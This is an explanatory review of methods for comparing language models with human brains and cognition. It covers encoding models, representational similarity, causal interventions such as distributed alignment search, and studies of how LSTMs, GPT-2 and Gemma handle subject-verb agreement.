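A static word vector represents a word by the same numbers wherever it appears, so "mouse" has one vector for both the animal and the computer device. Most of what GPT2-XL predicted in these recordings therefore required little processing of words in context, even though that processing is why language models are interesting as models of comprehension.

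*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the same team's analysis to 45 models. Among models that use context, those better at predicting the next word were no longer reliably better at predicting brain activity. Transformers that process text only from left to right, like GPT2-XL, did no better overall than transformers that process the whole sentence at once, or than recurrent networks, which pass a running summary from word to word. Consistent with an earlier finding, all of these models beat static word vectors on all three datasets.

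If networks that process sentences in such different ways predict brain activity about equally well, a good prediction is little evidence for any one of them over the others as an account of human processing.

The overlap with simple features is also ambiguous, however. In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence. A feature that encodes only word position can predict this rise even if comprehension causes it. Hadidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the brain was tracking position, linguistic content that changes with position, or both. Their result shows that these datasets can't separate the explanations.

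### How far the criticism reaches

A reviewer of an earlier draft, writing in *Open reviews* (2025), accepts the criticism of random splits but warns readers not to dismiss the whole method. The reviewer, who has worked on many such studies, notes that the three datasets came from only 10, 5 and 5 people and used unusual material. An earlier study, with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording, found that models better at predicting words also predict brain activity better. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for simple features such as the number of words per second.

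Hadidi and colleagues agree that the problem is not general. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets had split its data at random. They also point out that large models are more likely to fit noise when there are few recordings, which could put GPT2-XL at a disadvantage against simple features. Their reanalysis therefore undermines the 2021 conclusions more than it undermines encoding models.

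*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) offers another defence. It compared 19 language models with recordings from six people reading the 243 sentences in the right-hand column above. Removing the models' positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text, lowered brain scores by up to 0.4. Three transformers trained on proteins instead of text showed no match with the brain. The main results held when Parra compressed the brain data from about 200,000 numbers per sentence to 50, so they did not come from having so many numbers to fit.

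The protein models rule out the explanation that any trained transformer will match the brain, whatever it has learned. But a match could still come from information specific to human language that requires no human-like processing of sentences, such as the information in static word vectors. Removing positional encodings lowers the match, which shows that position matters but not why. Without the encodings, models lose information about word order, which people need for grammar, but they may also lose the simple signals of position and length that predicted so much of the same data. The models had also learned to rely on the encodings, so removing them could disrupt many other computations.

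### Prediction or useful features

Even if better predictors of text also predict brain activity better, as the larger studies suggest, it wouldn't follow that the brain works by predicting words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) recorded brain activity in five people who each listened to about five hours of podcasts. They compared the recordings with 97 sets of internal states from language models, translation models and other language software. The better a set of states was for predicting the next word, the better it tended to predict brain activity (r = 0.847).

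They then replaced next-word prediction with two other measures. The first was how well a set of states could be used to reconstruct the other sets in general. The second was how well it could reconstruct the states of a model that translates English into German. Both measures also correlated strongly with how well the states predicted brain activity. By the 2021 reasoning, the second result would suggest that the brain is optimised for translating into German, even though the listeners presumably weren't translating.

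Antonello and Huth propose instead that the states of language models correlate with brain activity because the models have learned many generally useful features of language, such as parts of speech, topics and which noun a pronoun refers to. Training a model to predict words is one good way to teach it such features, but other kinds of training can work too. Anything that understands language probably needs many of these features, whatever it uses them for.

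A comparison of layers within one model supports this explanation. In nearly every voxel, the middle layers explained more activity than the last layers did. If prediction explained the match, the last layers should have matched the brain best, because they produce the model's prediction and so are best at predicting the next word. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a similar result for people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Transformers predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in all three languages, but surprisal did not reproduce the way brain scores changed from layer to layer.

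The brain may still predict words. Antonello and Huth consider this plausible, and argue only that encoding models are poor evidence for it. The results are better evidence that models and brains represent some of the same information than that they use the same process.

### Trying the method where the answer is known

Nobody knows the brain's algorithm, so it is hard to check whether a high-scoring model uses it. Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung (2023) therefore tested whether such scores identify the correct architecture when it is known.

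The two linear networks that add 36 and 59 show how a model can get a perfect score with the wrong method. The first network holds 36 and 59 and adds them, while the second holds 154 (36 + 2 × 59) and 59 and subtracts. If the first network stands in for the brain, an encoding model can recover its states perfectly from those of the second, since 36 = 154 − 2 × 59 and the same formula works for every other sum. An exact copy of the first network would also get a perfect score, so the score can't be used to distinguish the copy's method from the second network's.

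RSA does distinguish the two networks. For the sums 36 + 59, 40 + 59 and 36 + 62, the distances between states are:

| Pair of sums | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 and 40 + 59 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 + 59 and 36 + 62 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 40 + 59 and 36 + 62 | 5 | 3.6 |

The correlation is −0.92, so RSA correctly rejects the second network. But RSA can also reject a network for a trivial difference. A third network might work like the first, except that it stores the second number ten times larger and divides it by ten before adding. Its distances are 4, 30 and 30.3, and their correlation with those of the first network is about 0.01. RSA is sensitive to differences of scale between units that may not matter to the algorithm. An encoding model ignores these differences, as it does any difference that a linear map can undo.

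Comparisons among real language models with known architectures give a further reason for caution. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues studied 43 models, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. They measured which linguistic features, such as tense or the type of relative clause, best accounted for the distances in each layer, then compared these profiles between models rather than correlating the distances directly. Release date and model family were the strongest predictors of similar profiles, and architecture contributed little. If a brain had a profile like a transformer's, we could not infer that it processes sentences as a transformer does.

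### The similarity between one brain and another

A brain score also needs a standard for what counts as high. The noise ceiling estimates how well any model could predict the recordings, but two people who understand the same story may have somewhat different brain activity. A 2025 proposal, the **NeuroAI Turing test**, therefore uses the similarity between individual brains as the standard. If one person's brain activity predicts another's with a correlation of 0.3, a model that also reaches 0.3 matches a person as well as another person does, while a model that reaches only 0.15 is missing something that people share.

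This is a fairer standard than the noise ceiling alone, since researchers can apply the same analysis to both comparisons. If a flexible linear map inflates the model's score, it should also inflate the score between two people. The standard also allows for human variation. But where people use different methods, a model could meet the standard without using any one person's method. If half of a class adds in columns and the other half rounds, researchers can learn little about what either group does from the average similarity between two pupils.

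Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, combined a standard of this kind with three other requirements. To pass, a model had to:

- predict brain activity better than both simple features and deliberately spoiled versions of the model's states;
- reproduce the pattern of similarities found between brain recordings;
- predict particular brain responses less well when Jia removed a candidate mechanism, such as a certain kind of information, from the states used for prediction;
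- come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings.

No model met any of the four requirements in any of the 146 final comparisons. Looser rules would have produced many successes. In 196 of 414 tests of prediction, the model's states improved on the simple features. But Jia also required the states to beat the best control, and they did not do so in any of those 196 tests. The best control was often the same states shifted to the wrong moments in the recording, or random vectors of the same dimension.

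Failing such a strict test means little unless something can pass it, so Jia also tested brain recordings in place of the model on the second requirement. In one dataset, the recordings passed in 744 of 864 comparisons between separate runs. In another, where the comparisons were between different people listening to a podcast, the recordings did not pass overall. Their average advantage over a shuffled control was 0.023, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

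That second check limits what we can conclude, because if one person's brain can't pass as a model of another's in the podcast data, a language model's failure there is no evidence that it differs from people. Jia's preprint also covers only certain models and recordings, and many of its comparisons rest on few independent recording sessions. It shows clearly how easily a positive score can arise, but it is weaker evidence that language models and brains have little in common.

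### Why a shared geometry leaves the algorithm open

Better controls and larger datasets can make it more certain that a model and a brain represent the same information, but they can't show what either does with it. For example, two pupils might both write a 1 in the margin whenever the units add up to ten or more. One adds in columns and then adds the 1 to the tens. The other adds by rounding, writes the 1 out of habit and never looks at it again, so finding the 1 in both margins wouldn't show that they add the same way.

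If we recorded only the two pupils' notes, an encoding model could use what the rounding pupil wrote in the margin to predict the column pupil's carry perfectly. The two tables of distances in RSA would also be identical for that part of their work. Yet the 1 affects only one pupil's answer. Jalouzot and colleagues point out that researchers may be able to read a feature from a network's states simply because it correlates with another feature that the network uses.

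The same gap exists in the brain data. A voxel's response may correlate with the number of words in a sentence because the brain counts them, because longer sentences take more work, or because blood flow builds up over time. The encoding model gives the same prediction in all three cases.

Removing information from an encoding model doesn't close this gap. Jia removed a candidate mechanism from a language model's recorded states after the model had finished running, so the removal could change the prediction of brain activity but not the model's answer. This is like copying a pupil's notes and erasing the 1 from the copy. To find out whether the pupil uses the 1, we would have to change it in the original notes before the pupil finishes the sum and see whether the answer changes.

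## How interventions test whether a network uses an intermediate result

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that researchers can record and alter any internal state of an artificial network, limited only by computing power. This can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c. Under hypothesis 1, it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Under hypothesis 2, it first computes T = b + c and then adds a. For the input (2, 3, 4), S is 5 and T is 7, and both hypotheses give 9. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs, and the hypotheses predict the same answer for all of them. Even a perfect score on all 1,000 would therefore give a likelihood ratio of 1, which doesn't favour either hypothesis.

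### Removing a state

**Ablation** removes or neutralises part of a network to see what fails. Suppose that hypothesis 1 is true, that one unit holds S and another holds c, and that the next layer adds them. Researchers can ablate the unit that holds S by replacing its state in different ways:

| Replacement | New state | Answer to 2 + 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 |
| Mean over all inputs | 9 | 13 |
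| Resampled from another input, here (6, 1, 5) | 7 | 11 |

The answer changes each time, so this network needs the unit to get the sum right. The wrong answers also indicate what the unit holds, because it stores S as a plain number. In a large network, a state of zero usually has no such simple meaning, so an ablation shows how much damage it does but not what information is missing.

The result also depends on what replaces a unit's state. Suppose a third unit always holds 10, and the next layer subtracts 10 to cancel it. Setting this unit to zero changes the answer from 9 to −1, although the unit carries no information about a, b or c. Replacing its state with the mean, which is also 10, changes nothing. But the mean can be unlike any state the network has on a real input. In the networks that place numbers around a circle, the mean position is the centre, where no number lies. Resampling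 avoids this by using a state from a real input, though the result then depends on which input researchers draw.

An ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses. Suppose two units both hold S, and the next layer averages whichever of them are not zero. If we set one to zero, the average is just the other unit's value, so the answer is still 9. We have to set both to zero to see that the network needs S. An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged therefore shows that the network can do without a component, but the network may still normally use it.

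To test whether a set of components is *sufficient*, researchers keep those components, remove everything else and check whether the network still gives the same answers. If the units for S and c pass this test, the network needs nothing else from that layer. But another set of units might also pass.

### Pushing a state in one direction

**Steering** adds a chosen direction v to a network's internal state x while it runs, so that the state becomes

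x + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. Researchers often choose v by subtracting the network's average state on one kind of input from its average state on another.

In our example, adding 2 to the unit that holds S raises the answer from 9 to 11. This shows that a change in that direction is enough to change the answer. But adding 2 to T under hypothesis 2, or to c under hypothesis 1, would also give 11. Researchers can therefore use steering to control a network well without learning which intermediate result it computes. A large change can also put the network in a state that no input would produce, and its response may have little to do with how it normally works.

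### Swapping a state between two inputs

An **interchange intervention** tests a more specific prediction. Researchers run the network on a source input, such as (6, 1, 5), and record its state at one location. They then run it on a base input, such as (2, 3, 4), replace the state at the same location with the recorded one, and let the network finish.

For the source input, S is 7 and T is 6. If the location holds S, the network should now add 7 and 4 and answer 11. If it holds T, it should add 2 and 6 and answer 8. In fact, nearly every simple hypothesis about the location predicts a different answer:

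| What the network uses from this location | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| a | 13 |
| b | 7 |
| c | 10 |
| S = a + b | 11 |
| T = b + c | 8 |
| The complete sum | 12 |

If the network answers 11, that is evidence that it relied on the state we replaced, since otherwise it would still have answered 9. It also suggests that the new state was enough to make the network continue as if S were 7. Ablation with a resampled state is the same operation, but researchers usually use it to measure how much performance drops, whereas here we predict a particular answer.

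One swap isn't enough, and some swaps can't distinguish the two hypotheses. With (3, 1, 5) as the source, hypothesis 1 predicts 4 + 4 and hypothesis 2 predicts 2 + 6, so both give 8. Researchers need many pairs of inputs for which the hypotheses predict different outputs.

However, the swap would also produce 11 if the location held a and b separately and the network added them only later. To test for this, researchers can try swapping just the part that might hold a. If the answer becomes 13, the network has kept a separate from b.

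*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a similar sum and compares it with **probes**, which are simple classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's internal states. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, probes could read the relation between two phrases from nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that the relation affected the model's answer from only a few of them. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use.

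### From one swap to a whole algorithm

To test an entire algorithm, researchers write it as a **high-level causal model**, a diagram of variables and the operations that connect them. The model for hypothesis 1 has arrows from a and b to S, and from S and c to the answer. They then need an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and gives a rule for translating that part's states into the variable's values.

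The high-level model is a **causal abstraction** of the network if changing the network and then translating the result always has the same outcome as translating the change and making it in the model. If τ stands for translation, then

τ(network after a change) = model after τ(the change).

This must hold for every input and for every change that the alignment covers. In our example, when we put the source's S into the network, its answer must be the same number we get by replacing 5 with 7 in the diagram.

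A variable may be spread across several units. Suppose a network has to record whether x and y are equal, and two of its units hold max(x − y, 0) and max(y − x, 0). Both units hold 0 if x and y are equal; otherwise, one holds a positive number and the other holds 0. The rule for translating the units into the variable is then "equal if the two units hold the same value". The network may also contain units that correspond to no variable, just as the way a pupil holds the pencil corresponds to no step in column addition.

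Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is what it means for a physical system to implement an algorithm. A network can have causal abstractions at different levels of detail, since a coarse and a fine high-level model can both be causal abstractions of it.

Networks rarely match a model perfectly, so researchers report the **interchange intervention accuracy** (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer / all swaps tested.

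We need to compare the score with a baseline. With single digits there are a million ordered pairs of inputs, and hypotheses 1 and 2 predict the same answer for 6.7% of them. If we test for S at a location that holds T, the IIA is therefore 6.7%. It is also 6.7% at a location the network doesn't use. On a task with two possible answers, a score near 50% may be no evidence for the hypothesis.

### Finding a variable that many units share

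So far we have assumed that one unit holds S. A network could instead mix S and c across two units:

u = 0.6S + 0.8c

v = 0.6c − 0.8S.

If the next layer computes 1.4u − 0.2v, the answer is still S + c. The base input gives u = 6.2 and v = −1.6, and the source input gives u = 8.2 and v = −2.6. Swapping u gives an answer of 11.8, and swapping v gives 9.2. Neither is 11, the answer that swapping S would give, so a researcher who tested only single units would wrongly conclude that the network does not use S.

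The mixing is only a rotation, however, so we can undo it. Rotating the states back gives S = 5 and c = 4 for the base, and S = 7 and c = 5 for the source. We replace the base's S with 7, keep its c, and rotate forward again. This gives u = 7.4 and v = −3.2, and the answer becomes 11.

Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced **distributed alignment search**, which learns it. Researchers choose a high-level model, a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy. The search starts with some rotation, makes many swaps and measures how far the network's answers are from those of the high-level model. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed.

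Searching over rotations makes the method much more powerful than trying units one by one, but a high score now means that *some* rotation makes the network behave as predicted, and the search was set up to find such a rotation.

### Taking the high-level model from psychology

The high-level model can come from a theory of how people solve a task. For example, Geiger and colleagues note that a person might add the first two numbers and then add the third, which is our hypothesis 1.

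The 2023 experiments used a task that psychologists have long given to people and animals to study reasoning about relations. A solver sees two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they match in only one. The right answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). The usual theory is that people first judge whether the objects in each pair match and then compare the two judgements.

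Geiger and colleagues trained small three-layer networks until they solved the task perfectly, then tested this theory against two rivals. In one rival, the only intermediate result is whether the left pair matches. In the other, it is the identity of the first object. All three high-level models give the right answer on every input. The best alignments that the search learned had these accuracies, where 0.50 is chance:

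| Intermediate results | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

When the team searched only groups of whole units, the best score for the psychological theory in layer 1 was 0.60, so they needed a rotation to find the variables.

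The high score in the middle row doesn't conflict with the theory, because a network that judges both pairs also judges the left one. The bottom row is more informative because it rules out the rival theory at this level of flexibility. The team also checked whether the state for "the left pair matches" was just a record of the two objects, a and b, side by side. They searched that state for the identity of the first object and scored no better than chance. By contrast, a similar check on a language model trained to compare words found that what looked like a relation between two words was almost entirely a record of the words themselves.

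The scores in the table may be somewhat too high because they come from the same data that the search used to learn the rotations. They are also evidence only about the networks, so showing that people use the same algorithm requires separate evidence. If the psychological theory is wrong about people, a network with an IIA of 1.00 shares the theory's algorithm but not one that people use. The experiment tests whether a network uses a stated algorithm, which is a more precise question than whether it works like a person.

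### When the alignment does the computing

A rotation is a limited kind of alignment. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the alignment to be any reversible function. They proved that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least for the swaps that researchers use in practice.

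The main assumptions are that no layer loses any information about the input, that for every possible answer each layer has some state that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to have a place for each variable. These assumptions are plausible for language models, but they do not hold for a network whose hidden layer contains only a and T, because that layer has lost the separate values of b and c, so S cannot be recovered from it.

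But suppose the hidden layer also carries b, although no later layer uses it. On the base input it holds a = 2, T = 7 and b = 3, and the next layer adds a and T. The network clearly follows hypothesis 2. We can nevertheless relabel the three numbers without losing anything:

S = a + b

c = T − b

b = b.

This gives S = 5, c = 4 and b = 3. Now we replace S with the source's value, 7, and translate back. The new a is 7 − 3 = 4, T is still 4 + 3 = 7, and the network outputs 11, as hypothesis 1 predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, even though the network never adds a and b. The relabelling adds them, then changes a by the amount needed to produce the predicted total.

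Distributed alignment search would not make this mistake here, because the relabelling stretches the states as well as rotating them, and no rotation gives the predicted answer on every swap. But because the method allows only rotations, it would also miss S in a layer that holds S + 2c and c, where the next layer subtracts one from the other. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether they have allowed too much flexibility or too little, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

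Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. When they repeated the experiment with the pairs of objects using flexible, non-linear alignments, the theory of two judgements now scored nearly perfectly in all three layers. It even scored over 80% in a network with random weights.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With flexible alignments, they got an IIA of 100% for a simple algorithm in *untrained* models. These models can't do the task at all, so the high accuracy must come largely from the alignment.

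Replies to this objection try to limit what an alignment may do, for example by requiring it to work on new cases. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable alignment exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues regard such an alignment as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a flexible alignment on sentences with some names, it failed on sentences with other names. Geiger and colleagues likewise think generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach these questions.

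Testing on new cases is necessary, but our example shows that it is not always enough. The false alignment for S works for all numbers because it uses a correct rule rather than a memorised list. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar case, a logic circuit that never compares its second pair of inputs separately. A reversible relabelling turns it into a circuit that does.

A second approach is to state in advance how the network encodes information. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test one such proposal, in which a network combines each item with its position and adds up the results. With ⊗ for the operation that combines them, the state for our base input would be

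2 ⊗ first + 3 ⊗ second + 4 ⊗ third.

Replacing the first number with 6 then means subtracting "2 ⊗ first" and adding "6 ⊗ first", so the proposal determines what a swap should do. Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to small networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers. When they replaced the networks' own states with states built from the formula, the networks still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time. For large language models reading simple sentences, the formula accounted for at least 60% of the variation in the states they examined. This is a good way to reduce the freedom of the alignment, but the formula describes how inputs are encoded, and an intermediate result such as S would need its own proposal.

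As a control, the 2023 study also ran distributed alignment search on networks with random weights. Using only rotations, the search could not raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input. A score from a trained network therefore means more if the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes *interchange intervention training*, which trains a network to have a chosen causal structure. Researchers can use such a network as a positive control. A method that can't find S in a network trained to use it is too strict.

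### Swaps that create unfamiliar states

An interchange intervention takes its replacement from a real input, but the resulting combination of old and new states may never occur on any input. In the earlier network, two units both hold S and the next layer averages them. If we swap only one, the units hold 7 and 5, which no input could produce. The average is 6 and the network answers 10. From our earlier table, we would wrongly conclude that the location holds c. Swapping both units gives the correct result of 11.

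Rotations create a subtler version of this problem. Suppose a network follows hypothesis 2 but also has two spare units. The first holds S, but later layers don't use it. The next layer adds twice the second unit's value to the answer, but that value is 0 on every ordinary input. Swapping either unit alone leaves the answer at 9.

Suppose we swap along the diagonal between the two units, a direction in which both change by the same amount. The units hold (5, 0) on the base input and (7, 0) on the source input. The part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the new state is (6, 1), and the network answers 9 + 2 = 11. The swap has carried information from a unit that has no effect into a unit that normally carries no information. The result looks exactly as if the network used S, and distributed alignment search could find this direction because it can rotate an axis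 onto the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues called this kind of result an interpretability illusion in 2023. They worried that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the network works, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations from distributed alignment search still let researchers predict and control what a network does. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the method, co-wrote both the criticism and the reply.

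The reply is reasonable if the aim is control, since the diagonal swap does change the answer to 11. It does not help with the question of shared algorithms, because the network in our example gets its ordinary answers without using S. To address that question, researchers should check what each part of the direction does by itself, and whether the swapped states resemble states that real inputs produce. They can also ablate the first spare unit. If the network never needed it, the answers to ordinary sums will stay the same, though they could also stay the same because a backup takes over. Neither test is decisive alone, but if swapping a unit changes the answer and ablating it does not, there is reason to doubt that the network normally uses that unit.

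### Several explanations for one network

More than one algorithm can pass an intervention test, even with strict alignments. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

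The team first looked for parts of the network that could do the task with everything else removed. They found 85, and on average each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to match each one to places in the network where swaps would always give the predicted answer. They found 159 such alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

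Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer spare units, but this effect levelled off after four tasks. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

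These counts overstate the problem for our purposes. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. For a comparison with people, only the algorithm matters, so a network that computes S in two places still counts as computing S. But differences in location cannot explain the result that two different algorithms both passed perfectly.

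The networks were also tiny, and their tasks had only four possible inputs apart from added noise. That leaves few swaps on which two algorithms could give different results, whereas our sum has a million. Richer tasks may therefore allow fewer rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues rightly say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in language models has to show that it does.

They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. An engineer who wants to predict or correct a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. That isn't enough for someone who asks whether a network and a person use the same algorithm, because the human algorithm may be only one of several that pass the swap tests. In that case, the swaps have narrowed the candidates, and further tests should target the intermediate results on which the remaining ones differ.

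### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

All these methods start with a proposed algorithm, which researchers may not have for complex tasks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, meaning an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, without first specifying what it is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

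Sun and Toneva sample such networks because nobody can list them all. They take network A and alter components that were irrelevant to the task in earlier interventions, producing a variant that should still use A's algorithm. They then check whether A's internal states are more similar to the variant's or to network B's, counting states as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. They do the same starting from B, and repeat the procedure n times.

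If the two networks share an algorithm, B should look like just another variant of A, so A's own variant should be the closer one only about half the time. If they don't, each network's own variant should nearly always be closer. With s for the number of comparisons in which it is, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two comparisons, so 20 rounds have 40. If a network's own variant is closer in 22 of them, the congruity is 0.9. If it is closer in 38, the congruity is 0.1.

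Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it as transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, while the other two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and only 0.01 between a network that sorts and one that counts. The score therefore reflected how similar two algorithms were, as well as whether they were the same.

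It also agreed with earlier findings that two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, solve the task differently on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them.

This improves on a single comparison of internal states, because the variants show how much those states can differ when the algorithm stays the same. But researchers must first know which components are irrelevant, and the ablations used to identify them can be misleading. If a component that seems irrelevant is really a backup, the altered network may not run the same algorithm. Applying the criterion to a person and a language model would be even harder, because researchers would need variants of the person's brain that differ only in parts the task does not use.

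## Which human-like intermediate steps have been found in language models

Nobody can make variants of a person's brain on demand, so researchers who compare language models with people usually start from a step that psychologists or linguists think people take. They look for that step inside a model and change it there. Most rely on older research for the claim that people take the step, or assume it.

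### Remembering the number of the subject

A verb has to agree in number with its subject, however many words come between them. People sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is" instead of "The keys to the cabinet are", and more often when the noun in between differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does here. To get the verb right, a speaker has to keep the subject's number in mind or recall it when they reach the verb.

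Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for this step in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The network had learned only to predict words in Wikipedia. The team set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether it still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Two units stood out:

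| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys | 100% | little change | little change |

Chance accuracy is 50%. Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowers it only for singular ones, so the two units seem to encode grammatical number rather than being important for everything.

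Each unit has a memory that the network updates at every word:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new value.

The network sets f, which controls how much of its old memory a unit keeps, and i, which controls how much new information it stores. Both lie between 0 and 1. To remember that the subject of "The boys near the car" is plural, a plural unit should have f = 0 and i = 1 at "boys", which replaces the old memory with a new value, say 1. At "near", "the" and "car", it should have f = 1 and i = 0, which keeps the 1 and prevents the singular noun from changing it. The recorded values of both number units came close to this pattern. Another unit followed the structure of the sentence and had strong connections to the number units, so it may help control when they store and release a number.

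A probe could also recover the subject's number from the rest of the network just after the subject, but its answers reversed once a second noun with a different number appeared. Those other units recorded only the number of the latest noun, which is enough for "The boys greet" but not when "near the car" separates the subject from the verb.

### From the network's weakness to a prediction about people

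A network with so few number units should make errors when it has to remember the number of two subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the units hold the number of "boy" until "knows", so they can't also hold the number of "farmer" until "watches". The network should therefore make errors on "watches", even though "watches" is closer to its subject than "knows" is. Without "near the fathers", "farmer" is the last noun before "watches", so the units that record the latest noun can help.

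Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested subject-verb number agreement in Italian. They examined an existing network and trained 19 more from different random weights. When a singular noun followed a plural subject, removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance. On the longer nested sentences, the existing network did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. It tended to give that verb the number of the outer subject.

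The team then tested 61 native speakers. Each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and a third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number. Failing to notice the wrong verb counted as an error. If people also rely on a small store for number, a conflict between the two subjects should cause more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, and it did. The conflict should also have a larger effect when an extra phrase separates the inner subject from its verb. People did make more errors when the phrase was there, but the difference in the effect of the conflict was not significant.

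People also stayed above chance on the inner verb of the longer sentences, although only just (p = 0.028). Lakretz and colleagues think this casts doubt on a shared mechanism. But they suggest the mechanism could still be shared if the network can keep track of only one distant subject, while people can keep track of two and would fail at three. The experiment didn't test sentences with three.

All 20 networks also did worse with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb than with a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb, whereas people in several languages, including Italian, make more mistakes when the noun in between is plural. The tasks differed too, since people looked for mistakes and the networks predicted verbs.

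This is still the most informative of the grammar studies. The researchers looked inside a network, worked out where its method should fail, and then tested whether people fail in the same place. The match was partial. They would have had no reason to run this test if they had only measured the network's accuracy on ordinary sentences.

### The same failure in transformers

Transformers have a similar weakness. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English sentences. All four made almost no errors on the inner verb when it came straight after its subject. When three words separated the subject and verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", the models fell below chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural.

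GPT-2 may not fail because its memory is full, as the LSTM's was. A transformer doesn't have to keep the subject's number in a memory cell, since its attention heads can look back at every earlier word. The study measured only outputs, so the cause of the failure is unknown. Its claim about people comes from the Italian experiment, and it didn't test people on the English sentences. The models date from 2019, so the result may not hold for current ones.

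Early attempts to find the mechanism for syntactic agreement in GPT-2 were inconclusive. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found no strong evidence that any single attention head was responsible. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found that grammatical number became easier to decode after layer 7, but removing the circuits it identified did not substantially reduce accuracy. The 2023 paper suggests that several parts of the network may compute number redundantly.

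Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, makes verbs agree with their subjects. One attention head adds the subject's number (singular or plural) to the residual stream along a single direction. Neurons in later feed-forward blocks respond to this signal by raising the probability of matching verbs. The most important neuron favours plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

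The same head does this in English and Spanish. The researchers found the direction using English sentences. When they added it while the model read a Spanish sentence with a singular subject, the model switched to a plural verb. When they subtracted it from sentences with plural subjects, the model switched to a singular verb. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the intervention did not simply disrupt the model's predictions in general. The researchers found similar heads in two related models.

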